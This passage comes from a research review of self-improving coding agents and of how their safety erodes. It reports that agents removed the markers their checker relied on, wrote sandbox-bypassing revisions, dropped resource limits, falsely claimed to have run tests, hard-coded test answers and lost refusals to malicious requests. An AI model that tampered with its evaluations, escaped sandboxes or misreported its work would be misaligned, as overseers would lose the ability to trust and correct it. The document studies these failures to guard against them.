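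The main task was to work out a hidden rule from short strings of bits, some of which had the wrong label. Average accuracy on new examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The system kept only one improver at a time, and each improver selected its own successor, so a flawed version could also make the next round worse. After four rounds with GPT-4, a revised improver also beat the original on five new tasks. On one of them, finding solutions to logical formulas, the original scored 21% and the revised one 75%.

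The experiment also produced a small case of drift. The researchers had limited how often an improver could call the language model or the scoring function. When nothing enforced these limits, most of the first improvers still stayed within them, but selection favoured those that exceeded them because they performed better. The model also often left the written limits out when it revised the improver, giving simplification as the reason, so both rewriting and selection weakened the limits.

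In another test, Zelikman and colleagues measured what the model proposed before any selection. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 revisions of an improver that ran new code only in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. About 0.42% of the revisions appeared to bypass the sandbox, and a warning in the code didn't reduce the rate. If each of 80 successive revisions had an independent 0.42% chance of bypassing the sandbox, the chance of at least one bypass would be about 29%, and selection could then spread it if it raised the score.

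### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests and kept an archive of many versions. Their founder is a simple coding agent. Its scaffold gives a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The machine then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few working children have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
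2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, the machine stores it in the archive with its score. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The researchers used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks, compared with 20% for the founder. The agents had added a tool that could replace a few lines of a file without overwriting the whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

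To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The founder writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

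When the founder wrote every change, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. More than half of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly proposing and testing changes, without improving the agent that proposed them. Self-modification added the other 11 points. It also made the rewriting more reliable, since 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the founder wrote every change.

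Removing the archive did much more damage, because each bad change became the starting point for the next one. In the full system, the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that rejected every agent with a lower score than its parent would have ended that line. But keeping lower-scoring agents would also let an agent with unsafe behavior stay in the archive and produce new agents, as long as it could still edit code.

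On Polyglot, the founder scored about 14% both on the 50 tasks used for selection and on the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of this difference may be chance, because selection favors agents that happen to do well on the tasks used to select them. If forty equally good agents each had an independent 30% chance of solving any task, the highest score among them on 50 tasks would average about 44%, overestimating that agent's ability by 14 points. Testing the selected agent on new tasks removes this bias, but repeating the search doesn't, because each run again picks its highest scorer.

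The gains also transferred unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the founder's score. When the researchers replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the founder with that model solved 19%. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, whose tests had used o3-mini, beat the founder by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model. Much of its gain may have come from compensating for particular weaknesses of o3-mini.

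### What the agents could not change

The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the language model, the benchmark, the way the archive worked or the rule for choosing parents. This limits the recursion to finding better ways to use the same model. Zhang and colleagues imagine later versions that rewrite their own training code, but they left this out because training a model is expensive and complicated.

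The same restrictions limit drift. No agent could alter the model's learned behavior, lower the standard for passing a test or give itself extra children. Because the model stayed the same, an engineer could undo every change by restoring the founder's scaffold.

Code can still drift towards whatever a test rewards when the test is fixed. Gong and colleagues distinguish between an evaluator whose standards change and one that stays the same but is biased. The Darwin Gödel Machine prevents the first problem but not the second. Its researchers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, which ran in sandboxes under human supervision. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make an agent's faults worse over successive generations.

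### A perfect score without a solution

One of the researchers' own experiments produced a clear case of reward hacking. When Claude had a very long record of earlier work to read, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had not run any. The researchers set the machine the task of reducing these false reports.

To detect false reports of tool use, the researchers had the agent's program add a marker to the record whenever it used a tool. If the marker appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool report. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding false reports and one for using tools properly. The researchers hid the checking function from the agents, and found that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it.

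Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several ways to handle false reports, such as deleting them from the model's text. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes to the founder. It had removed the markers that the checking function searched for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the function found nothing.

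The agent's perfect score gave no sign that it had not solved the underlying problem. Zhang and colleagues noticed the failure, and the agent's stored code showed the reason. The archive records every change, so a reviewer can compare an agent with its parent, see which lines disappeared, and identify any descendants that may have inherited the change. It also keeps the agent that scored 1.67 points without cheating, which can serve as a replacement. Without the archive, the researchers would have had no easy way to tell where the perfect score came from.

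Like Eurisko's H59, the agent could alter the record that determined its score. It controlled the markers that the checking function relied on, though it could not see the function itself. Protecting an evaluator therefore requires protecting the information it receives. The researchers suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, like the code that Lenat moved to where his rules could not change it.

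### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are better at programming will also write better successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the scores used to choose parents with the best result achieved by any of each agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285.

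Their own machine combines the test results of a clade, which consists of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 each, while agent B passes only 4 but its two children pass 6 and 7. A looks like the better parent by its own score, but B's clade passes 17 of 30 tests and A's passes only 12. The machine usually chooses the agent with the better clade as the parent, though its choices are more random early in the search, when it has few results.

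Clade results predicted the success of later descendants much better, with a correlation of 0.778. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. Agents with more test results count for more in these correlations. Without this weighting, the advantage was smaller on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406) but large on Polyglot (0.873 against 0.357).

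Starting from the same founder, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks out of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231. A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks began with a stronger founder and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks not used in selection, the resulting agent scored 40.1% and its founder 34.8%, so most of the gain carried over.

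Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. Their actual system only estimates these values, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Even the true values would measure success on the tests, which may leave out much of what people want.

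Like Harris's lineage exponent, a clade's value depends on what an agent's descendants achieve, but here the search has a fixed budget and looks for one good final agent. A drawback is that an agent also benefits when its descendants cheat. If B's second child had passed its seven tests by tampering with them, B would also have got credit for those passes and more chances to reproduce. To correct this, the machine would have to remove the child from the archive and recalculate the results of all the child's ancestors.

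### Rewriting the way changes are made

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at the tests also helps an agent rewrite itself, because both involve programming. This connection is weaker in most other fields. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at revising its own code. The machine turns test results into instructions for the next change using a fixed procedure that no agent can improve.

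Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* by combining the part of an agent that performs tasks with the part that makes changes, and letting the agent edit both. The agents added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance to the part that makes changes. These additions were also useful in new fields. Agents that had developed while reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots were still good at producing improved agents for grading mathematical solutions, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes changes.

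*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists an earlier system, Gödel Agent, as another that can edit its own procedure for making changes. The systems in this section differ in how much they leave fixed:

| System | What the agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver, including how it picks a successor | The language model and the scoring function |
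| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and working methods | The model, the benchmark, the procedure for requesting changes and the rule for choosing parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Tools and working methods | The same parts, with a different rule for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | Tools, working methods and the procedure for making changes | The model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents |

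*Hyperagents* also reports preliminary experiments in which the system could revise the rule for choosing parents. An agent with control of that rule might give its own lineage more children without doing better on any test. The paper does not claim to show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, and in its main experiments the models, tests and tasks stayed the same.

Other systems do change their weights. Zhang and colleagues cite several from 2024 and 2025 that update a model with data it generated or gathered by interacting with its surroundings. If a system revised both its weights and its procedure for making changes, most of the parts listed as fixed in the table would no longer be fixed, and a reviewer who read only its scaffold would miss part of each change.

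Control can also be weaker when an agent changes its own code during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it is running. Testing the agent before a task can't cover a tool it writes halfway through.

### What an objective test leaves open

The systems described here mostly follow Harris's advice to select programs by objective criteria. That takes away the reward for deceiving human judges, but the agent that removed the markers did not need to deceive anyone to get its perfect score. An early scoring function for the Self-Taught Optimizer gave an accuracy of over 1,000% because it mishandled answers in an unexpected format.

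*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a program that does well on tests can fall short of being a good program. Coding agents were given 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents built new software rather than rewriting themselves, but they used the same cycle of changing code, testing it and selecting a version to continue from.

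Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. A second set, hidden from the agents, tested the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests might check whether it can join two tables and whether it can group the results, while a hidden test would check a query that does both. The specification already required such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

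Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on hidden tests was still 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on visible ones, depending on the search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two rates, but none eliminated the gap. Larger programs had larger gaps. On tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the gap never exceeded 21 points, while on those with over 25,000 lines it reached 100, with a program passing every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though individual results varied widely around this trend.

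Not all of this is cheating. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent may also build each feature honestly and fail at the harder task of making them work together. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would fit either explanation. The distinction matters for judging an agent's motives, but selection that uses only the visible tests would keep both kinds of program.

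The typical gap persisted as the agents made more revisions, and the most severe cases often got worse. No search method consistently did best. With Codex, keeping the version with the highest visible score gave the largest gap, but with OpenCode it gave a smaller gap than a branching search.

If the company behind the coding assistant replaced customer ratings with automatic tests, it could at least measure how far new versions drift towards those tests by writing a second set and keeping it hidden from the assistant. The tests in the second set would combine features in the way customers do, and the company would use them only to check versions that the first set had selected. A growing gap between results on the two sets would be an early sign of drift. If the company also chose versions by their results on the second set, later versions would adapt to those tests too, and it would need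 new hidden tests to measure the gap.

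## Tests of whether safe behaviour erodes without an attacker

A coding agent that gets better at passing tests may also become more willing to write malware, even if none of the tests involves malware. Most experiments with self-rewriting agents would not reveal this, because they measure how well the agents program. A few studies let agents improve at ordinary tasks and also measured their safety, usually by sending them harmful requests and counting refusals. Deliberate corruption is a separate danger. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contaminated benchmarks can leave lasting flaws in later versions of a self-modifying agent.

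### Changes to weights

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these studies, separately tested changes to agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls that produces an answer). Each row of the table compares a system before and after it improved.

| What changed | Model | Ordinary work | Safety measure | Before | After |
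|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Training on coding problems it set itself | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | UI-TARS-7B | Training on computer tasks of rising difficulty | Unsafe actions completed in 140 test cases | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Three rounds on 50 software problems | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
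| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 20 rounds on programming exercises | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The model in the first row was trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them, while a Python program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the models' share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The difference between two HarmBench scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could explain the smallest drop. But the same models also lost 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,300 requests and a standard error of about 0.4 points. In a separate run, the researchers measured safety every ten steps over 200 training steps and found a gradual decline.

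The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but the training did not reward refusal either. Refusals may therefore have faded because nothing maintained them, rather than because the training favoured models that refused less. Researchers could test whether self-improvement matters by training a second copy of the starting model for equally long on coding problems that people wrote. If its safety fell as much, the cause would be further training on code in general. The starting models already gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests, so the results may not carry over to a commercial model with much stronger safety training.

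In the second row, a system called SEAgent learned to operate a computer by clicking and typing. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers. Afterwards, it began editing the video. Greater capability can't be the whole explanation. More capable agents tend to complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, but the share of cases in which SEAgent showed an unsafe intention also rose in most categories. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for tasks involving phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for those involving reCAPTCHA tests, which are meant to keep programs out.

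### Changes to memory

SE-Agent, the coding agent in the third row, had the largest drop in refusals, even though its weights did not change. It wrote down strategies from its earlier work and read them before each new request. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Before the change, the agent's prompt was a single sentence telling it to be a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt also invited it to learn from previous successful tasks and included the strategies and memories, so the two prompts differed in content, length and instructions. When Shao and colleagues added a warning that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%. The wording of the prompt therefore matters, but this result doesn't show how much of the loss came from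 the strategies and how much from the added length.

Another experiment tested whether memories of past success could mislead an agent. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three successful and three failed past interactions. In one, a medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had worked before. Seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average with the memories, and in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the experiment shows how misleading experience can affect an agent but does not measure how often an agent would accumulate such experience on its own.

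They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, using Qwen2.5-72B. Every ten rounds, they tested it with ten queries. Its behaviour remained stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. With only ten queries per test, each one changes the result by ten percentage points, but the logs support the researchers' account.

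The ratings may have encouraged bad behaviour. The paper's appendix includes a prompt for a simulated drone buyer, who must give high scores only to a salesperson who lies about what the drone can do. If the refund experiment used similar ratings, it shows that an agent adapted to an evaluator that rewarded dishonesty, but it doesn't show that ordinary customers would have had the same effect.

### Changes to tools and workflow

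The tool experiment had no before-and-after comparison. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks and could save a program written for the first task to reuse in the second. For example, a model might write a tool that unpacks an archive and later use it on an archive built to write files outside the intended folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the model used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

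These figures show that agents often reuse code without considering new risks, but not that reuse made the agents less safe, because they might have written equally unsafe code from scratch. In a second tool experiment, agents almost always accepted outside software containing hidden malicious code, but that result concerns attackers rather than unprompted drift.

The workflow experiment comes closer to a test of external selection. Over 20 rounds, a program called AFlow proposed changes to how a model answered programming exercises, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring workflow. That workflow made three attempts at each problem and combined them. On requests for malicious code, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

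This could reduce refusals even if none of the attempts was less safe than before. Suppose each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing, as the original workflow did, and the last step always selected an answer over a refusal. The workflow would then refuse only when all three attempts did, about 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The measured refusal rate was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so this may not be the full explanation, but it shows how a feature that helps with programming can weaken refusals as a side effect.

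### When experience shows that breaking a rule pays

An agent can also change because it learns that ignoring its training brings better rewards. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of task. After initial training, the weights stayed fixed and the agents learned only from a record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

In the first task, a model could solve mathematical problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 units from its score, or by writing code, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 units, so a model that could solve it either way scored higher without code. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so writing code gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

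The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to use code. One learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same question. They then tested both copies, the original model and GPT-4.1-mini on 157 hard problems, first without any history and then after up to five rounds spent mainly on easy problems.

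| Model | Code use without history | After five rounds | Accuracy without history | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

All four models used code less, and the two trained copies ended with lower accuracy than the original. The original model's accuracy fell by only seven problems out of 157, which could be chance, but the copies' losses of 13 and 14 points are harder to explain that way. Avoiding code is not dangerous in itself, but the experiment tests whether a trained habit survives contrary experience, and code had not been worth using on the easy problems. A comparison with an equally long history of hard problems, where code had been worth using, would show whether the content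 of the history or its length mattered more.

In the second task, eight agents based on Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. If the number colluding reached a set threshold, everyone's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, the colluders lost 20%. With a threshold of four, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% for the untrained model, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose when the threshold was two or four and generally fell, often almost to zero, when it was six or eight. In one run with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, the number colluding rose from five to seven to all eight.

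Because the history grew in every condition, length alone can't explain why collusion rose in some and fell in others. The agents were responding to past payoffs. But "collusion" may be a misleading name. In the example prompt, agents choose whether to invest in a shared pool, and success benefits everyone, including those who kept their money, without harming anyone outside the group. The agents learned from experience to resume a profitable form of cooperation that training had taught them to avoid.

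In the third task, eight agents bargained over a number, such as a limit on night-time noise, for six rounds. Some were instructed to raise it and the others to lower it. A proposal counted as a violation of the agent's role if it did not move the number in the assigned direction. Over 87 scenarios, violations increased for Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low after DPO training. This result counts against the paper's general conclusion that such training offers little protection. How long the protection lasts may depend on how strongly the later rewards conflict with the training.

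### The claimed trilemma

These experiments show that erosion can happen, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that under certain conditions it must. They consider societies of agents that learn from one another, and claim that no such society can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuous self-evolution:** the agents keep learning and changing.
- **Complete isolation:** they receive no further human guidance or other outside correction.
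- **Safety invariance:** they stay as closely aligned with human values as they were at the start.

The argument represents safety as a probability distribution, π*, which gives the ideal probability of every possible output by human standards. Let P be the system's actual distribution. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P gives less probability to outputs that π* favours. If safe outputs have a total probability of p under π* and q under P, then:

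D(π*‖P) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is 99%, the right-hand side is zero when q is also 99%, about 0.07 when q is 90%, and 0.64 when q is 50%. So a large loss of safe outputs always produces a large divergence, but a large divergence doesn't always mean a loss of safe outputs. A system that answered every request with the same harmless sentence would not be dangerous, but it would be far from π* because the ideal distribution contains many other safe and useful answers. Gong and colleagues similarly warn against treating a collapse in the variety of a model's output as a safety failure.

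In each round of the model, the agents generate a limited number of outputs, perhaps filter them by their own standards, and train on what remains. Isolation means that the next state of the system, Θₜ₊₁, depends on its present state, Θₜ, but receives no new information from π*. A result called the data processing inequality then gives:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that an isolated system can't gain information about human standards by processing what it already has. This is correct but much weaker than the claim that safety must decline.

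One reason is that the two sides can be equal, so the system may keep all the information it started with. Another is that a system can have information without acting on it. Suppose the founder contains a complete written safety standard but follows it only 90% of the time. It could generate answers, discard those that break the standard and train on the rest until it followed the standard 99% of the time. Its behaviour would become safer without any new information from outside. The inequality is also trivial unless π* is uncertain and the system's state provides evidence about it. If π* is one fixed distribution, its mutual information with anything is zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

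Wang and colleagues also argue that limited sampling creates blind spots. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a refusal of some rare but dangerous request, and the system trains on 5,000 outputs a round. The training data then has about a 61% chance of containing no such refusal, in which case nothing in that round directly maintains the behaviour. With 50,000 outputs, the chance is below 1%. Even when the refusal is missing, the system loses the behaviour only if training on the other examples makes it less likely. That may well happen in a neural network, where the same weights affect many behaviours, but it depends on the network and the data.

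### Which assumptions would have to fail

A system could avoid the trilemma by not being isolated, either because people correct it or because its feedback contains information about human standards. Contact with the outside world is not enough without such correction or information. Absolute-Zero gets its feedback from a program that checks code, which contains no information about which requests a model should refuse. The coding assistant's customers provide some information about what people want, so the argument doesn't apply directly to the assistant. But customers can still rate flattery highly, so a system outside the trilemma isn't necessarily safe.

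Keeping an unchanged copy of the founder's safety standard and consulting it every round would also be enough. In the paper's model, the next state depends only on the agents' current parameters, and an archive breaks this assumption. If the archive instead counts as part of the system's state, the stored information never declines. The agents might still misinterpret the standard, as with the fixed core that Ellen's critics proposed, but the inequality doesn't measure how well they interpret it.

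The system could also stop changing, or change only parts that don't affect its safety. Or its makers could accept a limited loss of safety. The inequality doesn't give a rate of decline, so safety could keep falling forever and still fall only slightly. If a system lost 0.1 percentage points of safety in the first round, and each later loss was half the previous one, it would never lose more than 0.2 points in total, which would be acceptable for many purposes.

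An isolated system could also counter this erosion by generating more examples of rare dangerous requests and training on its own refusals. This would cover the blind spots its designers had anticipated.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues examine Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and two closed systems. On Moltbook they found agents agreeing on false claims, gradually abandoning restrictions, and falling into repetitive exchanges. They describe Moltbook as open-ended, so it isn't a clear example of the complete isolation their argument requires. They also did not compare the Moltbook agents with a matched group that did not learn from one another. They attribute the gradual loss of restrictions to growth in the context, the text a model reads before it answers. Such a loss can happen in a single long conversation, even if no agent passes anything on to a later version.

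### Finding the cause of erosion

None of this shows how common such drift is. Researchers chose the systems, the tasks and in some cases the misleading experience, so their percentages don't estimate how often self-improving agents in general would drift. In their October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues report that experience from harmless tasks has reduced safety in tests of web-based and embodied agents, but they present drift through selection only as a possibility.

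Testing whether safe behaviour erodes without an attacker requires following a system through many updates. The evidence should show whether repeated choices change the kinds of candidate updates that appear later. It should record where each candidate came from, what it is allowed to affect, and what evidence counts against it. Together with information on how the system selected each update, these records could show whether small local choices add up to drift.

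A test along these lines would start with candidates that are all harmless by the same standard, so that nobody has planted the fault. The system would then improve at its ordinary work while researchers gave every candidate the same fixed safety tests, or probes. The results would have no influence on which candidates survived. The researchers would record the rejected candidates as well as the selected ones, since a decline among the survivors alone could have several causes:

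| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Selection | A parallel system in which chance decides which candidate survives |
| Forgetting | A copy trained for equally long on ordinary data from another source |
| Longer context | The same agent with an equally long but irrelevant history |
| Noisy measurement | Repeated tests of a version that has not changed |

Suppose the coding assistant's refusals fall by ten points over 100 nights when customers choose the winning version, and by eight points when it is chosen at random. Most of the decline would come from the assistant's own rewriting, and better customer ratings would do little to prevent it. If refusals stayed level under random choice, the customers' choices would be the likely cause of the decline. The company would need to run several copies of each arrangement to allow for random drift.

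Forgetting can reduce an agent's safety or only its ability. An agent that stops using code on hard problems has become less capable but, as Gong and colleagues point out, not necessarily less safe. Erosion may also last only as long as its cause. The customer-service agent, for example, might have stopped granting unreasonable refunds once customers stopped rewarding it for doing so.

The number of probes limits how small a change they can detect. If two versions each behave unsafely in 5% of cases and each faces 1,000 probes, their measured rates will typically differ by about one percentage point by chance. A real increase of 0.1 percentage points a night would be too small to detect from one night to the next, but after 100 nights it would amount to ten points, which a comparison with the founder would easily reveal.

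Some existing experiments could provide part of this evidence with little extra work. AFlow produces a series of candidate workflows as it searches, and Shao and colleagues report safety results for the original workflow and the winner. Running the same 160 requests through every candidate would show whether workflows that scored higher on programming also refused less often, or whether the winner was an exception.

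## Experiments on stopping and undoing unsafe changes

If tests show that the coding assistant has begun to delete files without permission, the company still has to take that version out of use and replace it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues studied this stage in self-improving programs. In many of their runs, an unsafe program kept running even though the current tests exposed its fault and the archive held a correct program.

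### Programs that need permission

The programs in the study perform small tasks that require permission: reading data in a login session, writing files inside a permitted folder, using a tool within an approved limit, and acting with a user's consent. Each test is a series of events in which requests alternate with changes to the permissions. In one recorded case, a program received two requests to publish, the user withdrew consent, and two more requests arrived. The program carried out all four because it had stored the user's consent and didn't check whether that consent was still valid.

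Every lineage begins with a founder that behaves correctly. In each generation, a language model called the editor proposes two revised versions of a program. The editor never changes. The researchers usually ask it to make the program use fewer resources without changing what the program is allowed to do. In the consent task, asking the user counts as 12 units and acting counts as one, so a program can lower its total a lot by asking once and reusing the answer. In the recorded case, the repair raised the total from 16 units to 50 because the program now had to ask four times.

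The test environment independently checks whether each action is permitted and keeps its own record of what the program did, so a program can't hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. Nor can a program succeed by refusing everything, because a fully correct program must also complete all the permitted work.

### What passes, what runs and what the editor revises

A self-improving system has to decide which versions pass its tests, which version to run, and which version to edit next. The same version can fill all three roles, but it doesn't have to. For example, the company behind the coding assistant could serve the original version to customers while the assistant edits a newer one, or serve the newer one while the assistant edits the original.

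To separate the last two decisions, the researchers ran 72 histories with three editors. After four generations of full testing, they changed the rules so that permission also depended on a grant from higher up or on how the service classified a resource. The founders still behaved correctly, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were now unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

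When the system continued to edit the current program, the editors soon repaired unsafe programs. The faults persisted when the system chose programs from its archive by their old scores. The researchers compared four rules for choosing programs over the next six generations. Under each rule, the system chose a program to edit 432 times and a program to run 432 times.

| Scores used to choose the version to edit | Scores used to choose the version to run | Unsafe versions edited | Unsafe versions run |
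|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 47 | 132 |
| Current | Old | 0 | 132 |
| Old | Current | 46 | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Rechecking only the version about to be edited did not change which program the system ran. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the editor had just proposed a program that passed the current tests, but the system ran an older one with a better recorded score. The coding assistant's company would make the same mistake if it corrected the file that the assistant revises each night but kept serving customers last month's highest-rated file.

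Rechecking a version before running it removed all 132 unsafe cases, even when the system was still editing unsafe programs. It also required 23% more tests, a modest increase if a single unauthorised action can do serious harm.

### Scores that go out of date

The researchers also tested whether existing self-improvement software has this problem. They built 48 histories with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code, and with the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that choose parents and manage the archive. The permission rules changed after the eighth edit. When the systems relied on old scores, 22 histories ended with an unsafe program, although each of their archives contained a correct alternative. Those 22 programs were still in place after 100 edits.

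In one history, the third edit had produced a program that stored permissions. Its recorded score was about 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. The system kept choosing the third edit's program because nothing had triggered a recalculation of its score.

In a matched set of runs, the researchers rescored every archived program after 20 edits and let the search continue to 60. They also tested the resulting programs on combinations of events that neither the editors nor the selection process had used.

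| Result after 60 edits, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores helped a lot, but the three remaining unsafe programs had faults that the original tests could not detect. One program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all requests. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the program treated its old decision about request B as current. The original tests never ran events in an order that revealed this fault.

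The unsafe choices under old scores all came from GPT-5.6 Sol's histories. In another task, which used a real program for enforcing access rules, old scores preserved unsafe programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 of 24 histories, so which editor is most at risk seems to depend on the task. Current scores again led to a correct program every time.

### When every proposal fails

A program can keep running even after it fails an up-to-date test. Many systems keep the current program if no proposed replacement passes. This is sensible if the current program works, but if it has also failed, the system keeps running a program known to be faulty.

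The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both proposals failed along with the incumbent. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left the program unsafe, while returning to the founder made it safe. Both rules had the same proposals and test results, so the difference can only have come from the choice of which program to run.

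In longer runs, covering 198 related histories, an unsafe program ran in 346 generations after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected the incumbent and both proposals, and the system ran the same code as before. All but one of these generations involved Qwen3 Coder, and they came from only nine starting programs, so the number doesn't indicate how often this would happen elsewhere. Better detection would not have helped in these cases, because the tests had already found the fault.

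### Whether to edit the failed version or the founder

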